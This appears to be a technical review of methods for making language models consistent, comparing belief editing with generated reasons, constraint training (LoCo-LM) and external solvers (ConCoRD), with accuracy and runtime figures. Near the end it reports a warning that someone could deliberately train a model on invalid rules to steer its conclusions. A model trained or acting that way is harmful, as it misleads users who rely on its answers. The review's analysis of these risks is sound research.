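In one case the model chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, as the animal with the best camouflage in the Sahara. Its stated reason was that the gyrfalcon is common in the Middle East and blends into the Sahara's sand.

The search in step 2 scores each possible next word on how naturally it continues the text and on how likely it makes the given answer. The weight on natural continuation is meant to fall as the sentence grows, but with the chosen setting it falls only from 0.57 to 0.43, so the two criteria count about equally throughout. The search is slow because it writes out a full continuation for every candidate word.

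Niwa and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters (OLMo, Pythia and RedPajama) on three question sets. Accuracy on held-out questions rose in all nine combinations, by 2.0 to 4.2 points over the unmodified model. The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 points is measured against a version that suppressed wrong answers and strengthened correct ones but left out the reasons. That version scored 2.3 to 6.9 points below the unmodified model, so including the reasons improved accuracy.

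The method corrected 87% to 94% of the training questions that the model had answered wrongly, but it also spoiled 4% to 11% of the answers that had been right. Because far more answers had been right than wrong, the method spoiled between six and nine answers for every ten it corrected across all nine combinations. For OLMo on HotpotQA, which has about 70,000 training questions, the rates imply about 4,200 corrected answers and 2,500 spoiled ones.

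The removed sentences also may not have been beliefs in the sense used by BeliefBank and REFLEX. The model wrote them to fit a given answer, and the method doesn't test whether the model judges them true. Only 20% to 32% of their text matched the models' pretraining data, which Niwa and colleagues read as a sign that the models had formed new beliefs, but newly invented justifications would match just as poorly. No person checked whether the sentences were plausible or whether the "true" ones were true. The tests covered only accuracy on the three question sets, so they don't show whether the models became more consistent.

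### Choosing between a solver and training

Training the constraints into the model saves a modest amount of running time. A LoCo-LM took 2,405 seconds to answer BeliefBank's questions, while the same base model with ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds, a difference of about a tenth of a second per statement. But the training has to be repeated for each new model and probably for each change in the rules, whereas a rule in a solver can be changed by editing a clause. Training is therefore worthwhile when a model answers many questions under rules that rarely change.

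A solver is also easier to inspect, because a developer can see which clauses overturned an answer and remove a bad rule. A trained model gives only its new answer. Niwa and colleagues' sentences offer some explanation, but nobody has shown that they caused the errors.

Training has an advantage over a solver on questions that nobody anticipated, as the gains on unseen subtypes show, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Even when trained with the combined rules, Llama 2 7B broke about a quarter of the applicable implications and gave the same label to a statement and its negation 18% of the time. A solver with hard rules would prevent both errors among the statements in its graph, provided the rules don't conflict.

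Both methods can turn right answers into wrong ones, but a solver leaves the original answers available. Training overwrites the weights that produced them, and it can also harm abilities the rules don't cover, such as handling negated sentences or predicting ordinary text. A mistaken rule is therefore more dangerous in training than in a solver, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model on invalid rules to steer its conclusions.

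A solver is the safer choice when rules change often or when someone must be able to trace an error. Training suits stable rules and open-ended questions, as long as the developer also tests negations, new wordings and unrelated text. A solver can also check a trained model's answers. Calanzone and colleagues expect this to improve consistency further, but they didn't test it.
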